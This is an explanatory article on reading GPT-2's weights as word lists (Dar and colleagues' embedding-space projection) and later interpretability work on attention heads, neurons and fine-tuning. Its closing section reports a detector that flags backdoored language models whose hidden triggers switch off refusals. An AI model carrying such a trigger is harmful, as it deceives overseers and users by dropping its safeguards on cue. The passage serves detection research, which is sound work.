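# Guy Dar and co-authors: reading, comparing and joining language models through their vocabulary

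## How a model's weights are translated into scores over words

A language model predicts the next piece of a text. It stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has between 117 million and 1.5 billion weights, depending on the version, and a person can't interpret any of them individually. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain what such a network computes. Most of its methods involve feeding texts through the model, recording the activity inside it and looking for patterns. This takes computing time, and a pattern found in one set of texts may not hold in another.

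In September 2022, Dar, Geva and two colleagues published *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, which proposes a way to read a model's weights directly. They multiply a weight vector by the model's own table of word vectors, which gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring words serve as a reading of the weight vector. The procedure needs only matrix multiplication and no input text, and a researcher can apply it to a single vector without using the rest of the model.

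In 2023, Guy Dar, Mor Geva, Ankit Gupta and Jonathan Berant presented a scheme for interpreting every kind of weight in a full transformer in terms of words at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The transformer is the network design behind GPT-2 and most language models since. The scheme extends two earlier results. Elhage and colleagues (2021) had interpreted weight matrices in terms of words, but only in simplified models with at most two attention layers and no other kind of layer. Geva and colleagues (2022) had worked on full-size models, but only on one kind of weight, the feed-forward values.

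### The parts that matter

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words and word pieces from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 entries. The embedding matrix E has one column for each entry, a vector of d numbers. In GPT-2 medium, the 345-million-weight version the paper concentrates on, d is 1,024. The model replaces each token with its column of E, and the vector then passes through 24 layers. A hidden state is the vector the model holds for one token position after a given layer.

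Each layer computes an update and adds it to the hidden state instead of overwriting it. The hidden state is therefore a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, GPT-2 multiplies the hidden state by E, the same table it used to turn the input tokens into vectors. This gives one score per vocabulary item, and the items with high scores are the likely next tokens.

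Since 2020, interpretability researchers have used a technique called the logit lens, which multiplies a hidden state from a middle layer by E to get the model's provisional prediction at that point. This should work if each layer changes the running sum only a little, because the hidden state then resembles a final one. The translation of weights builds on this technique.

Each layer has two modules. The attention module moves information between positions and consists of heads, 16 per layer in GPT-2 medium and 384 in all. Each head has four sets of weights (query, key, value and output), but they act only in pairs, so two matrix products describe the head. The query-key matrix W_QK determines how strongly positions attend to one another. For hidden states x and y, written as rows, the raw attention from x to y is x W_QK yᵀ, which the head then scales and normalises. The value-output matrix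 W_VO determines what the head adds to a position's hidden state, which is y W_VO for each y the position attends to, weighted by the attention. Both matrices are d by d, and neither depends on the input.

The feed-forward module works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, each with an incoming weight vector called its key and an outgoing weight vector called its value. The neuron takes the inner product of the hidden state with the key, passes the result through a fixed non-linear function, multiplies the value by the resulting number, and adds the product to the hidden state. These keys and values are different from the ones in attention and are only named by analogy with them.

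### The derivation

Feed-forward values are the easiest weights to translate. The model adds them to the hidden state, and multiplying a hidden state by E gives scores over words, so multiplying a value by E should show which words its neuron promotes. Geva and colleagues had already done this.

Keys never enter the sum. They only meet it in an inner product, and here the paper needs one more step. Let E' be a right inverse of E, a matrix for which EE' = I, the identity. Such a matrix exists whenever the vocabulary has at least d items and the rows of E are linearly independent. Inserting EE' changes nothing, so for a hidden state h and a weight vector w

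h · w = h(EE')w = (hE)(E'w).

hE contains the model's provisional score for each vocabulary item, and E'w also has one number per item. The inner product multiplies each pair of numbers and adds the results. A key can therefore be read as a list of words with scores, and the neuron responds more strongly the more closely the model's provisional scores agree with that list.

For an attention head, the same insertion happens on both sides. With the hidden states of a text stacked as the rows of X, the attention scores X W_QK Xᵀ become (XE)(E' W_QK E'ᵀ)(XE)ᵀ. The middle matrix has one entry for every pair of vocabulary items, and a large entry means a position representing one item attends strongly to a position representing the other. W_VO becomes E' W_VO E, which maps scores over words to scores over words. With 50,000 items, such a matrix has about 2.5 billion entries per head, so a reader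 looks only at the k pairs with the highest scores, called a top-k list. The paper's lists for heads run to 50 pairs.

A head can also be split into smaller pieces. W_VO is the product of a tall thin matrix and a short wide one, so it equals a sum of column-times-row terms, 64 of them for a head in GPT-2 medium. Dar and colleagues call each of these columns and rows a subhead. Each subhead is a vector, so it can be translated in the same way as a feed-forward key or value.

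| Weight | Exact projection | Projection used in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward value v | vE | vE |
| Feed-forward key k | kE'ᵀ | kE |
| Query-key matrix W_QK | E' W_QK E'ᵀ | Eᵀ W_QK E |
| Value-output matrix W_VO | E' W_VO E | Eᵀ W_VO E |
| Output subhead | multiply by E | multiply by E |
| Query, key and value subheads | multiply by E'ᵀ | multiply by E |

In the middle column, weights that write into the residual stream need only E, and weights that take their input from it need the inverse, E'. The right-hand column replaces E' with Eᵀ, the transpose of E, so every vector gets the same treatment.

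In a toy model with d = 2 and three words, suppose the columns of E are cat (1, 0), dog (0.8, 0.6) and tax (0, 1). A feed-forward key (1, 0.2) then scores 1.0 for cat, 0.8 + 0.12 = 0.92 for dog and 0.2 for tax, so a reader would call it an animal neuron. An attention head with W_VO = [[0, 1], [0, 0]] maps the row vector for cat to (0, 1), which scores 0 for cat, 0.6 for dog and 1 for tax, so attending to "cat" pushes the prediction towards "tax". Of the nine word pairs, (cat, tax) scores highest at 1.0, followed by (dog, tax) at 0.8.

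Translating words back into weights is also useful. For example, Belinkov's team removes sensitive information from a model by projecting neurons into vocabulary space, demoting the problematic tokens there and embedding the result again. Belinkov (2025) describes this method in *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*, a talk that calls for interpretability methods fit for real-world use.

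### Why the transpose and not a true inverse

The identity above holds for any right inverse of E, and when the vocabulary is larger than d there are infinitely many. They all give the same inner product but different lists of words, so the identity doesn't determine which list is the meaning of a key. The standard choice would be the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, which gives the scores with the smallest sum of squares. Dar and colleagues use it to join two models, where no one has to read the scores. For reading they use the transpose, which in general is not an inverse of E.

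In the toy model, the pseudo-inverse gives the key scores of about 0.63, 0.46 and −0.08. The hidden state (1, 0.5) has an inner product of 1.1 with the key, and its own scores are 1, 1.1 and 0.5. Multiplying these by the key's pseudo-inverse scores and summing the products gives exactly 1.1. With the transpose, the sum is 2.11, so only the pseudo-inverse preserves the inner product, although both methods rank the words in the same order.

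Dar and colleagues give up exactness because people read only the top of the list. They define an operation keep-k, which leaves the k entries with the largest absolute values and sets all others to zero, and require only that keep-k(xE) · keep-k(E'y) stay close to x · y. To test this, they drew 300 random vectors and compared the two quantities over all pairs with k = 1,000. The average agreement, measured as cosine similarity, was 0.83 for the transpose and 0.10 for the pseudo-inverse.

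The likely reason for this large gap is geometric. Multiplying by E magnifies the directions along which the word vectors vary most, and the pseudo-inverse undoes this by magnifying those along which they vary least. The largest entries on one side then tend to belong to different words from the largest entries on the other, and the exact answer depends on thousands of small terms that keep-k discards.

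The transpose's advantage over the pseudo-inverse depends on k, the number of words kept in the list. For k from 10 to 500, the transpose did better on random vectors and feed-forward values, and about equally well on hidden states. As k grew towards 30,000, the pseudo-inverse did better. Some reversal is inevitable, because the pseudo-inverse is exact by definition when the whole vocabulary is kept, and it matters little for the method as a reading aid, since nobody reads a list of 30,000 words. A later version of the paper adds GPT-2 base and large. Base behaves like medium, but in large the pseudo-inverse's score rises and falls sharply as k changes and is above the transpose's for most values of k. Dar and colleagues still recommend the transpose for large because it is more predictable, and they don't explain the pseudo-inverse's swings. The case for the transpose therefore rests on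 tests of particular models, and it is weaker for GPT-2 large than for the smaller two.

Dar and co-authors also justify the projection without using an inverse. A neuron responds when the hidden state contains something similar to its key, so one can find out what the key detects by measuring its response to every word vector. This is the same as computing kE, the transpose projection. Similarly, a head's score for a pair of words is the first word's vector times W_VO times the second word's vector. This seems the better argument for the method they use, but it has a gap. A key in layer 15 is applied to hidden states that 14 layers have already altered, not to bare word vectors. Its response to word vectors predicts its response to hidden states only if the two still resemble each other.

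### What the translation assumes

The translation therefore depends heavily on the premise that hidden states at every layer can be read through the embedding matrix E. The paper bases this premise on the residual-stream view and on earlier work, which observed that the last layers often barely change the stream. Support for the premise is more uneven in the early and middle layers.

The derivation also leaves out biases (constants that the model adds at various points) and LayerNorm, a step that rescales the hidden state. Dar and colleagues justify leaving out LayerNorm on the grounds that normalisation changes the size of an update but not its direction. This is only roughly right, because LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, and both can change a vector's direction. In the first version of the paper, they noted that one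 could absorb the learned factors into E. In practice, they project weights without LayerNorm and report that this works well, but they apply it to hidden states before projecting them.

The method also requires the model's output layer to be linear, with multiplication by E as the last step. GPT-2 meets this requirement, but BERT, an older Google model that fills in missing words, puts a small non-linear network before the final multiplication. Dar and his co-authors expect this to be a minor obstacle, mainly because matching the layers of BERT models still worked.

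The detector argument also relies on GPT-2 using the same table of word vectors for input and output. In a model with two tables, the input vectors differ from those that score the output, so anyone interpreting the weights has to choose which set to use. In a blog post on the heads of GPT-2 small, McCormick (2025) lists GPT-2, T5 and Microsoft's Phi-4-Mini as models that share one table, and reports that this kind of interpretation appears to work well on them.

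The method can only describe a weight in words, and Dar and colleagues acknowledge that other factors may be involved in what a weight does. Every vector, even a random one, has a top-k list, so a weight that tracks something no word names, such as position in the sentence, will still produce a list of 50 words.

In a Towards Data Science walkthrough that shares the paper's title, *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar (2022) calls the method a first step and does not expect it to be "bulletproof". Dar answers "at least partly, Yes" to the question of whether a transformer's operations can be recast as operations over vocabulary items.

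The paper's abstract also became somewhat more cautious. In September 2022, Dar and colleagues announced a "theoretical analysis" with "ample evidence for its validity". In the version published in the ACL proceedings the following July, they called the analysis a "conceptual framework" and the evidence "diverse", and added that the work focused mostly on GPT-2. However, they made a stronger claim in the closing sentence. They had first written that their findings opened the door to methods that work in embedding space, and now wrote that the findings showed one can, "at least in part", understand transformers there. "Framework" is the more accurate word because the projection used in practice differs from the one derived algebraically, so the case for the method depends mostly on the experiments.

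## Patterns found in attention heads and feed-forward neurons

To check whether the projection gives sensible results, Dar and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 medium and read the resulting lists. They examined the value-output matrices of all 384 attention heads and printed the 50 highest-scoring word pairs for a few of them. They did the same for some query-key matrices, and printed word lists for some feed-forward neurons.

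### Attention heads

In the table, an arrow points from an attended word to a promoted word, and a dash connects an attending word to an attended word. Layers are numbered from 0 to 23.

| Head | Matrix | Theme | Some of the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 19, head 4 | W_VO | British spelling | realise → Whilst, colour → Whilst, tyres → Whilst |
| Layer 18, head 1 | W_VO | Gender | women → Marie, actresses → Anne, Women → Jane |
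| Layer 21, head 12 | W_VO | Geography | Vietnamese → Nguyen, Turkish → oglu, Italy → zzi |
| Layer 17, head 6 | W_QK | Legal terms | legal – sentencing, judicial – criminal, legally – arbitration |
| Layer 0, head 9 | W_QK | Numbers | 59 – 27, 212 – 39, 63 – 26 |

In the British-spelling head, 45 of the 50 pairs end in "Whilst". The inputs even include "Nasa" and "Nato", which British newspapers write with only the first letter capitalized. Attending to almost any sign of British English therefore seems to make "Whilst" more likely, which would help the model stick to one variety of the language.

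The geography head links countries and nationalities to typical surnames and name endings, but these links are unreliable. For example, it links "Thai", "Laos" and the word piece "Cambod" to "Nguyen", a Vietnamese surname.

The query-key lists are harder to interpret. Most pairs in the legal head join two legal terms, but others join two forms of the same word, such as "recruited" and "recruit". The number head pairs two- and three-digit numbers, and the second number in a pair is usually in the twenties or thirties. A reader can tell that the head deals with numbers, but not what it does with them. An example in the first version of the paper is clearer. In head 2 of layer 0, "East" attends to "Middle" and "al" attends to "et", so the head appears to attend from the second half of a fixed phrase to the first.

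The order of the items in a pair also affects the label given to a head. In the first version of the paper, Dar and colleagues printed the value-output pairs in the opposite order from the last version, and described head 13 of layer 19 as guessing the first letter of a word. Its pairs include "senal" and "R", from "arsenal". In the last version, the same pairs run from the first letter to the ending. Other lists support the later order. For example, in head 9 of layer 20, "on" leads to "behalf" and "during" to "periods", which is the order in which a model would write them.

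The smaller checks on other sizes of GPT-2 gave similar lists. In GPT-2 base, one head maps "her" to "herself" and "they" to "themselves", and another maps "Saudi" to "Arabia". In GPT-2 large, a head maps "herself" and "she" to "Marie", much like the gender head in the medium model. For some of these lists, including both from GPT-2 base, Dar and colleagues kept only pairs in which both items occur in IMDB, a collection of 50,000 film reviews, which makes the lists look tidier than the raw output.

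### Neurons, and looking up a topic

Each neuron has two lists, one for its key and one for its value. For neuron 400 of layer 21, both lists consist of months. Neuron 29 of layer 19 has "thoughts", "memories", "subconscious" and "amygdala". Neuron 166 of layer 23 has word pieces that begin with k, such as "ks", "kish" and "kowski", so a theme can also be based on spelling.

Some themes reflect prejudices in the training text. In GPT-2 large, the lists for a neuron about poverty contain "impoverished" and "homeless", but also "Yemen", "Haitian" and "Africans". Dar and his co-authors warn that a weight may associate terms because of stereotypes in that text.

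The projection also works in the other direction, from a topic to a neuron. Dar and colleagues take a few words, subtract the average embedding of the whole vocabulary from each word's embedding, and average the results. They then rank all the feed-forward values by their inner product with this average. For "cm", "kg" and "inches", neuron 2917 of layer 20 ranks first, and its list includes "hours", "miles", "pounds" and "kilometers". For "python", "java" and "javascript", they show the neuron ranked third, whose list includes "filesystem", "debugging" and "Linux". For "horse", "dog" and "lion", they show the neuron ranked second, whose list includes many other animals.

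The ranking favours vectors that give the seed words high scores, so finding "inches" on the measurement list proves little. The rest of the list is more informative because it consists mostly of other units, including units of time, which were not among the seeds. However, Dar and colleagues don't show the two vectors ranked above the programming neuron or the one ranked above the animal neuron, so it is unclear how often the top result is useful.

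### How the examples were chosen

Dar and colleagues show about a dozen value-output heads from GPT-2 medium, all chosen by hand and all from layer 12 or above. For neurons, they drew examples at random from those whose 100-word key and value lists overlap by at least 15%. About 5% of the model's 98,000 neurons, or roughly 5,000, meet this threshold.

The examples show that some heads and neurons have lists with an obvious theme. Readable neurons occur even in early layers, such as neuron 621 of layer 4, whose list includes "newspapers", "columnist" and "broadcasts". But the examples can't show how common such lists are, because the neurons were drawn at random from only the 5% that passed. They also can't show that keys and values usually agree, since neurons were selected for that agreement.

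People may also find themes too easily, because fifty word pairs give them a lot of material and odd entries, such as "answered → Answer" in the gender head, are easy to ignore. Estimating the share of readable weights would require a random sample, ideally mixed with lists from random vectors and labelled by someone who doesn't know which lists came from random vectors.

### Do the lists match what the model computes?

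Dar and colleagues also ran two numerical tests. The first compares the weights with the hidden states that arise when the model processes text. They ran GPT-2 medium on 60 IMDB reviews and recorded the hidden state for every token after every layer. For each hidden state, they took the m weight vectors that were most active in that layer and computed

R_k = |top-k(ĥ) ∩ (top-k(x̂₁) ∪ … ∪ top-k(x̂ₘ))| / k,

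where ĥ is the projected hidden state, x̂₁ to x̂ₘ are the projected weight vectors, and k is 100. If 30 of the hidden state's top 100 words appear on at least one of the weights' lists, R_k is 0.3. For comparison, they kept the same weights and replaced the hidden state with one drawn at random from the whole set.

The correct hidden states scored higher than the random ones. In the best layers, R_k reached about 0.30 for feed-forward values, 0.25 for output subheads, 0.20 for value subheads and 0.14 for feed-forward keys. The most active weights of any one kind therefore covered at most about 30% of the hidden state's top words. These scores are hard to judge on their own because the paper doesn't state m, and a larger m adds more lists and so increases coverage. The comparison with random hidden states is more informative.

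The second test asks whether weights that work together have similar lists. It uses the Jaccard index, which divides the number of words two lists share by the number of different words on both lists combined:

Sim_k = |top-k(x̂) ∩ top-k(ŷ)| / |top-k(x̂) ∪ top-k(ŷ)|.

Dar and colleagues compared each key with the value of the same neuron and with the value of another neuron in the same layer. They did the same with the subheads of attention heads. Matched pairs were more similar than mismatched ones. The highest average similarity for any layer was about 0.08 for feed-forward keys and values, 0.06 for value and output subheads, and 0.02 for query and key subheads. With lists of 100 words, this corresponds to about 15, 11 and 4 shared words. Two random lists from a vocabulary of 50,000 would share 0.2 words on average, so even the 4 words shared by query and key subheads are well above chance.

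Both results are correlations, and some of the correlation is built into the model. A layer adds its active feed-forward values to the hidden state, so they should somewhat resemble the resulting state. A key is active when it points in a similar direction to the hidden state, and multiplying two such vectors by the same matrix tends to produce similar word lists, even if the words describe both vectors poorly. The tests show that the projection preserves relations between weights and hidden states, which must be true for the readings to be right. They don't show that the gender head makes the model write "Marie" after "actresses". Testing that would require removing the head and seeing what changes, which Dar and colleagues did not do.

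### Testing heads by removing them

Elhelo and Geva ran this kind of test in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024). Their method, MAPS, uses the same word-by-word matrix for W_VO, but they identify two problems with reading its highest entries. Some words have long embedding vectors, which can raise all their scores. The top entries may also involve only a few words, so the list describes a small part of what the head does. The British-spelling list has a version of this problem, since nearly all its pairs end in the same word.

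Elhelo and Geva instead first find the words on which the head acts most strongly, measured as the length of a word's vector after multiplication by W_VO divided by its length before. They then take the highest-scoring pairs for those words. In GPT-2 xl, the largest GPT-2, these pairs and the overall top pairs had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.01. Two reasonable definitions of a head's most important pairs therefore give almost completely different lists, which is a serious problem for labeling a head from its top 50 pairs.

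MAPS can also start from a known relation, such as country to capital. For each pair, such as France and Paris, it checks whether the capital's score is among the k highest in the country's row of the matrix. Usually k is 10, or 25 for the Llama models, which have larger vocabularies. If at least 15% of the pairs pass, Elhelo and Geva count the head as implementing the relation. They tested 20 relations in six models with up to 70 billion weights.

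They then compared these scores with what the heads produced on real prompts. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation across heads was 0.85 for country to capital and 0.90 for word to antonym, but only 0.46 for product to company. Some correlations were lower when the heads had context. For mapping a word to its last letter, the correlation was 0.67 when the head could attend only to the word itself, and 0.36 when it could also attend to the rest of the prompt.

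Removing heads gave the strongest evidence. In one model, accuracy at naming capitals fell from 97% to zero after Elhelo and Geva switched off the heads with the highest scores for that relation, while accuracy on control tasks hardly changed. Switching off random heads instead left capital-naming accuracy at 95%. Removing the heads for comparatives ("big" to "bigger") had a less specific effect, reducing accuracy from 91% to 20% on that task and from 92% to 63% on control tasks. Those heads presumably do other things as well, so a single label would not fully describe them.

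These experiments are good evidence that the projected matrix contains information about what heads do, at least when a researcher already has a relation to look for. Describing a head without such a hypothesis is harder. Elhelo and Geva gave GPT-4o each head's most prominent pairs and asked it to describe any pattern. It found one for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. Human judges found most of the descriptions plausible, but a description can fit the listed pairs and still misrepresent how the head behaves.

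### Neurons with mixed meanings

Many neurons have no single theme. The interpretability survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping directions. One neuron may then respond to several unrelated concepts, and its top-k list will either mix them or show only the strongest.

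In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) try to separate the concepts using only the weights. They start from kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few words have extreme scores and most have scores near the average. Earlier researchers had identified neurons in Llama-2-7B that each promote one clear concept. The median kurtosis of these neurons was higher than that of 90% of random neurons from the same layers. In OLMo-7B, the figure was 95%. Every vector has a top-k list, and kurtosis gives a way to tell a distinctive list from an arbitrary one without asking a person.

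Avrahamy and colleagues' method, ROTATE, searches for a vector that is close to the neuron's weight vector but has higher kurtosis. It then masks the words that contributed most and searches again, so that it doesn't find the same concept twice. After 50 rounds, the neuron has a set of vectors, which they call vocabulary channels, and each should correspond to one concept.

To test the channels, they sampled 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two in Gemma-2-2B-it. A language model described each channel and wrote 40 examples that matched the description and 40 that didn't. A channel passed if the matching examples activated the neuron significantly more than the others did. In Llama, 71% of channels passed in layer 18 and 58% in layer 22. In Gemma, 46% passed in layer 4 and 47% in layer 18. The best alternative, which used sparse autoencoders (networks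 trained to split a model's internal activity into separate features), scored between 34% and 49%. Random descriptions scored between 17% and 25%.

For Gemma, Avrahamy and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which repeatedly takes the top words of the neuron's own projection and masks them, but it did no better than chance. This is evidence against reading a neuron by working down its list, although the first few words may still be informative for neurons with one dominant concept. The random sampling also makes this a fairer test than the selected examples from GPT-2.

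However, the ROTATE scores depend on more than vocabulary reading. The channels come from the weights, but the language model that described them also saw passages of text on which each channel was most active. This fits with *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), where descriptions that combined evidence about a feature's inputs and outputs did best. Word lists seem to work better as one source of evidence than as a replacement for running the model.

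### Are early and middle layers readable?

The projection's main premise, that E can be used to read hidden states at every layer, does not always seem to hold. In an example from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), multiplying the hidden states of GPT-Neo-2.7B by the output matrix gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of 32. The tuned lens, which learns a separate correction for each layer, did give interpretable predictions at those earlier layers, which suggests that they contained the information in a different form. The test used hidden states rather than weights, but readings of keys rely on the same premise.

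Later work on weights is mostly consistent with this. Elhelo and Geva found heads for their relations mainly in the middle and upper layers, and GPT-4o could describe between 60% and 96% of the heads there, compared with 62% overall. Early heads may do things that word pairs can't express, such as tracking position, so this doesn't prove that the projection fails in early layers. Avrahamy and colleagues found that kurtosis rose sharply early in an OLMo model's training and became concentrated in the middle and final layers. They chose layers for their main tests partly because they expected the weights there to align with the vocabulary.

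Their results for Gemma are an exception. ROTATE did almost equally well in layers 4 and 18, and its lead over sparse autoencoders was slightly larger in layer 4. Gemma uses one table of word vectors for input and output, as GPT-2 does, and an early hidden state should still resemble the input vectors. In a model with separate tables, early weights may match the input table better than the output table. So the depth at which a reading becomes unreliable probably depends on the model, and we can't infer it for other models from results on GPT-2 medium.

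Some methods avoid the problem by decomposing weights without a vocabulary. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a 67-million-weight model into simple parts, most of which they can remove on any given input without changing the output much. They found that the parts in attention layers typically span several heads. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested short descriptions of when single weights matter. The descriptions held up on new text for 15% and 9.6% of the non-zero weights in two models trained to have few non-zero weights, but for only 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models.

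## What fine-tuning changed, read as words

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrower set of data. It usually changes the weights only a little, and Dar and colleagues asked whether a reader could interpret the change itself as words. They added a classification head to GPT-2 base, which has 12 layers. The head is a small set of new weights that turns the final hidden state into a "positive" score and a "negative" score. They then trained the head and the top three layers, numbered 9 to 11, to classify IMDB film reviews. They subtracted each old weight vector from the new one and multiplied the difference by E, as they did with other weights. They also used the three fine-tuned layers when they joined two models.

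### Two lists for every change

Dar and colleagues printed one word list for each difference vector and another for its negation. The second list contains the words that scored lowest in the first projection. Both lists matter because the sign of a change does not determine its effect. A neuron whose key moves towards "amazing" can push the verdict either way, depending on its value. Query and key subheads act only as a product, so reversing the signs of both would leave the head unchanged.

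One feed-forward key in layer 9 moved towards "amazing", "wonderful", "enjoyable" and "masterpiece". The list for its negation includes "Procedures", "Regulatory", "Payments" and fragments such as "coerc", which have little to do with films. Another key in the same layer moved towards "incompetence", "useless" and "pointless", and away from "inspiring", "innovative" and "enjoyed".

Some of the word lists mix positive and negative language, although Dar's walkthrough describes the difference vectors as emphasising words from either positive or negative reviews. One key moved towards "movie", "funny", "film", "stupid" and "crappy", which are typical of informal film reviews in general. A key subhead has "horrible" and "terrible" on the same list as "wonderful" and "beautiful", so it seems to respond to strong opinions of either kind.

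The changes in the classification head are readable too. The list for the negative label includes "lame", "incompetent", "bland", "mediocre" and "CGI". The list for the positive label includes "passions", "cherish", "loves" and "friendships", but more than half of its entries are word pieces such as "knit" and "etooth". The standard loss for two labels gives the label vectors equal and opposite updates, so the two lists probably show the same change in opposite directions.

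### How many changes were readable

Dar and colleagues drew four difference vectors at random for each kind of weight in each of the three layers and judged by eye how many had a relevant pattern. In the table, a weight "reads" if the model multiplies it by the hidden state and "writes" if the model adds it to the hidden state.

| Weight | Role | Layer 9 | Layer 10 | Layer 11 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
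| Feed-forward keys | Reads | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 12 of 12 |
| Value subheads | Reads | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 12 of 12 |
| Query subheads | Reads | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 10 of 12 |
| Key subheads | Reads | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 7 of 12 |
| Feed-forward values | Writes | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 12 |
| Output subheads | Writes | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 12 |

In total, 41 of the 48 vectors from weights that read showed a theme, and none of the 24 from weights that write did. These vectors were drawn at random, so they are better evidence than the attention heads, which Dar and colleagues chose by hand. The zero count also helps, because it shows that the same people, using the same procedure, did not see themes everywhere.

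Still, the raters knew what they were looking for, and two lists per vector gave them two chances to find it. They also applied a generous standard, counting a key subhead whose list includes "Then", "Instead", "Sometimes" and "Secondly", which can begin a sentence in any kind of text. The vectors are not independent either. "Stupid" and "idiots" appear on one side of all four value subheads from layer 10, so these four may reflect a single change. The experiment covers only one task and one model, which has 117 million weights.

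The most important thing missing is a control. Dar and colleagues could have fine-tuned a second copy of the model on the same reviews with the labels shuffled, which would remove any consistent link between words and labels. If "movie" and "cinematic" still appeared in that copy's lists, they would come from the text of the reviews rather than the sentiment task. If praise and complaint still fell at opposite ends, such lists would be poor evidence that a model had learned sentiment.

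Dar later co-authored *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023), in which adding a missing baseline of this kind changed the conclusion. Dai and colleagues had argued that in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, works like fine-tuning on those examples. Their evidence was that the two procedures cause similar changes inside a model. Deutch and colleagues made the same comparison in untrained models, which cannot learn in context. For attention outputs, the similarity was at least as high in the untrained model as in the trained one on four of five datasets, including 0.09 against 0.05 on one sentiment task. For attention patterns, the results were mixed, and on one dataset the similarity was much higher in the trained model (0.31 against 0.05). Deutch and colleagues also showed that a normalising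 step in the original measure could give two unrelated random changes a similarity of 0.25.

### Why the weights that write gave no readable words

Dar and colleagues call the split between reading and writing weights curious and don't explain it. One would expect the reverse from their theory, since feed-forward values need no inverse of E. In the pretrained GPT-2 medium, the word lists for these values also overlapped with the hidden states more than those of any other weight.

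The arithmetic of training suggests an explanation. Training moves each weight against its gradient, which measures how the loss (the model's error) responds to that weight. For a layer that computes y = xW, the gradient is xᵀδ, where δ is the error signal, meaning the gradient of the loss with respect to y. Summed over token positions i, the gradients for the key and value of neuron j are

key: Σᵢ cᵢⱼ xᵢ

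value: Σᵢ aᵢⱼ δᵢ

Here xᵢ is the hidden state entering the module, cᵢⱼ is the error signal at the neuron's input, aᵢⱼ is the neuron's activity, and δᵢ is the error signal at the module's output. A key therefore changes by a weighted sum of hidden states, and a value by a weighted sum of error signals. Query, key and value subheads also multiply the hidden state, so they change like feed-forward keys, while output subheads change like feed-forward values.

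In the sentiment task, cᵢⱼ tends to have opposite signs for positive and negative reviews, so a key moves towards the hidden states of one group and away from those of the other. In the top layers, hidden states project to the words the model predicts next. Projecting the change in a key should therefore rank the vocabulary with words of praise at one end and words of complaint at the other.

Whether error signals are readable depends on what the model is learning to produce. In *Backward Lens*, Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) projected gradients into the vocabulary while training models to complete a sentence with a new word. They proved that the error signal at the top of the model is then a weighted sum of word vectors, dominated by the vector of the target word. In one example, they trained a model to complete "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Paris". The hidden state entering the feed-forward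 module projected to "team", and the update moved the values towards "Paris". When they trained GPT-2 small to complete "Obama grew up in" with "Paris", the error signals projected to "Paris" in most layers, though some in the lower layers were hard to interpret.

Based on this result, Katz and colleagues also tried editing GPT-2 xl without the gradient. They added the target word's vector directly to the feed-forward values of one layer, scaled by that layer's input. This worked about as well as leading editing methods on the edited prompts, but it generalized less well to paraphrases than ROME, one of those methods. Changes to writing weights can therefore be changes in word space, at least when the training target is a word.

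In the film-review experiment, the target was one of two labels. If w₊ and w₋ are the head's vectors for the positive and negative labels, p₊ is the predicted probability of "positive", and t₊ is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one, the error signal at the final hidden state is

δ = (p₊ − t₊)(w₊ − w₋).

This is always a multiple of w₊ − w₋. A new classification head normally starts with random numbers, so at first neither this direction nor the changes it produces in the values correspond to particular words. Apart from the effect of LayerNorm, the values in layer 11 should also all move along nearly the same line, so their score of 0 of 4 may be closer to one failed reading than to four.

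The readable changes in the head fit this account, because the head multiplies the hidden state and so accumulates hidden states, as a key does. But as the head learns, w₊ − w₋ gains a component made of sentiment words, which should enter the error signals and then the values, making the values readable too. The values might stay unreadable if the head's random starting numbers outweighed what it learned. This is a guess, because Dar and colleagues show only the change in the head, not how large it was compared with the starting numbers.

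The evidence from Katz and colleagues also comes from a different setup than the experiment it might explain. They studied single edits to feed-forward layers with plain gradient descent, whereas ordinary fine-tuning takes many steps, usually with an optimiser that rescales each coordinate of the gradient. A more direct test would be to train GPT-2, with no new head, to write "positive" or "negative" after each review. If the explanation is right, the changes in the values should then become readable.

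The same arithmetic makes the readable results somewhat weaker evidence. A key that accumulates hidden states from film reviews will project to words from film reviews, even if its neuron has little effect on how the model classifies a review. The words show what kind of text drove the change, which is useful to someone without the training data, but they don't establish what the neuron now does.

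### Later ways of reading fine-tuning

Later researchers asked the same question about larger models and about training meant to make models safer. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), for example, is a case study of how toxicity changes under DPO, a method that trains a model on preferences between answers.

The weights that write to the residual stream, the attention outputs and feed-forward values, can hold a lot of information about fine-tuning even if their word lists make no sense. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) analysed how fine-tuning changed these weights. They split each matrix of changes into singular vectors, directions ranked by how much of the change they account for, and kept the top 20 per matrix. Without translating these directions into words, they ran the model on ordinary conversations, recorded the normal range of activity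 along each one, and flagged any text whose activity fell outside that range.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested this on models with backdoors, hidden triggers that switch off a model's refusals. In eight of nine setups, the method flagged at least 93% of responses to prompts containing the trigger. In the ninth it flagged 67%, probably because the trigger words were common in the ordinary conversations. False alarms stayed below 1%. On five of the backdoored models, their method caught 99% to 100% of the triggers, while BEAT, an existing detector, caught 0.3% to 32% at a false-alarm rate of 2%.

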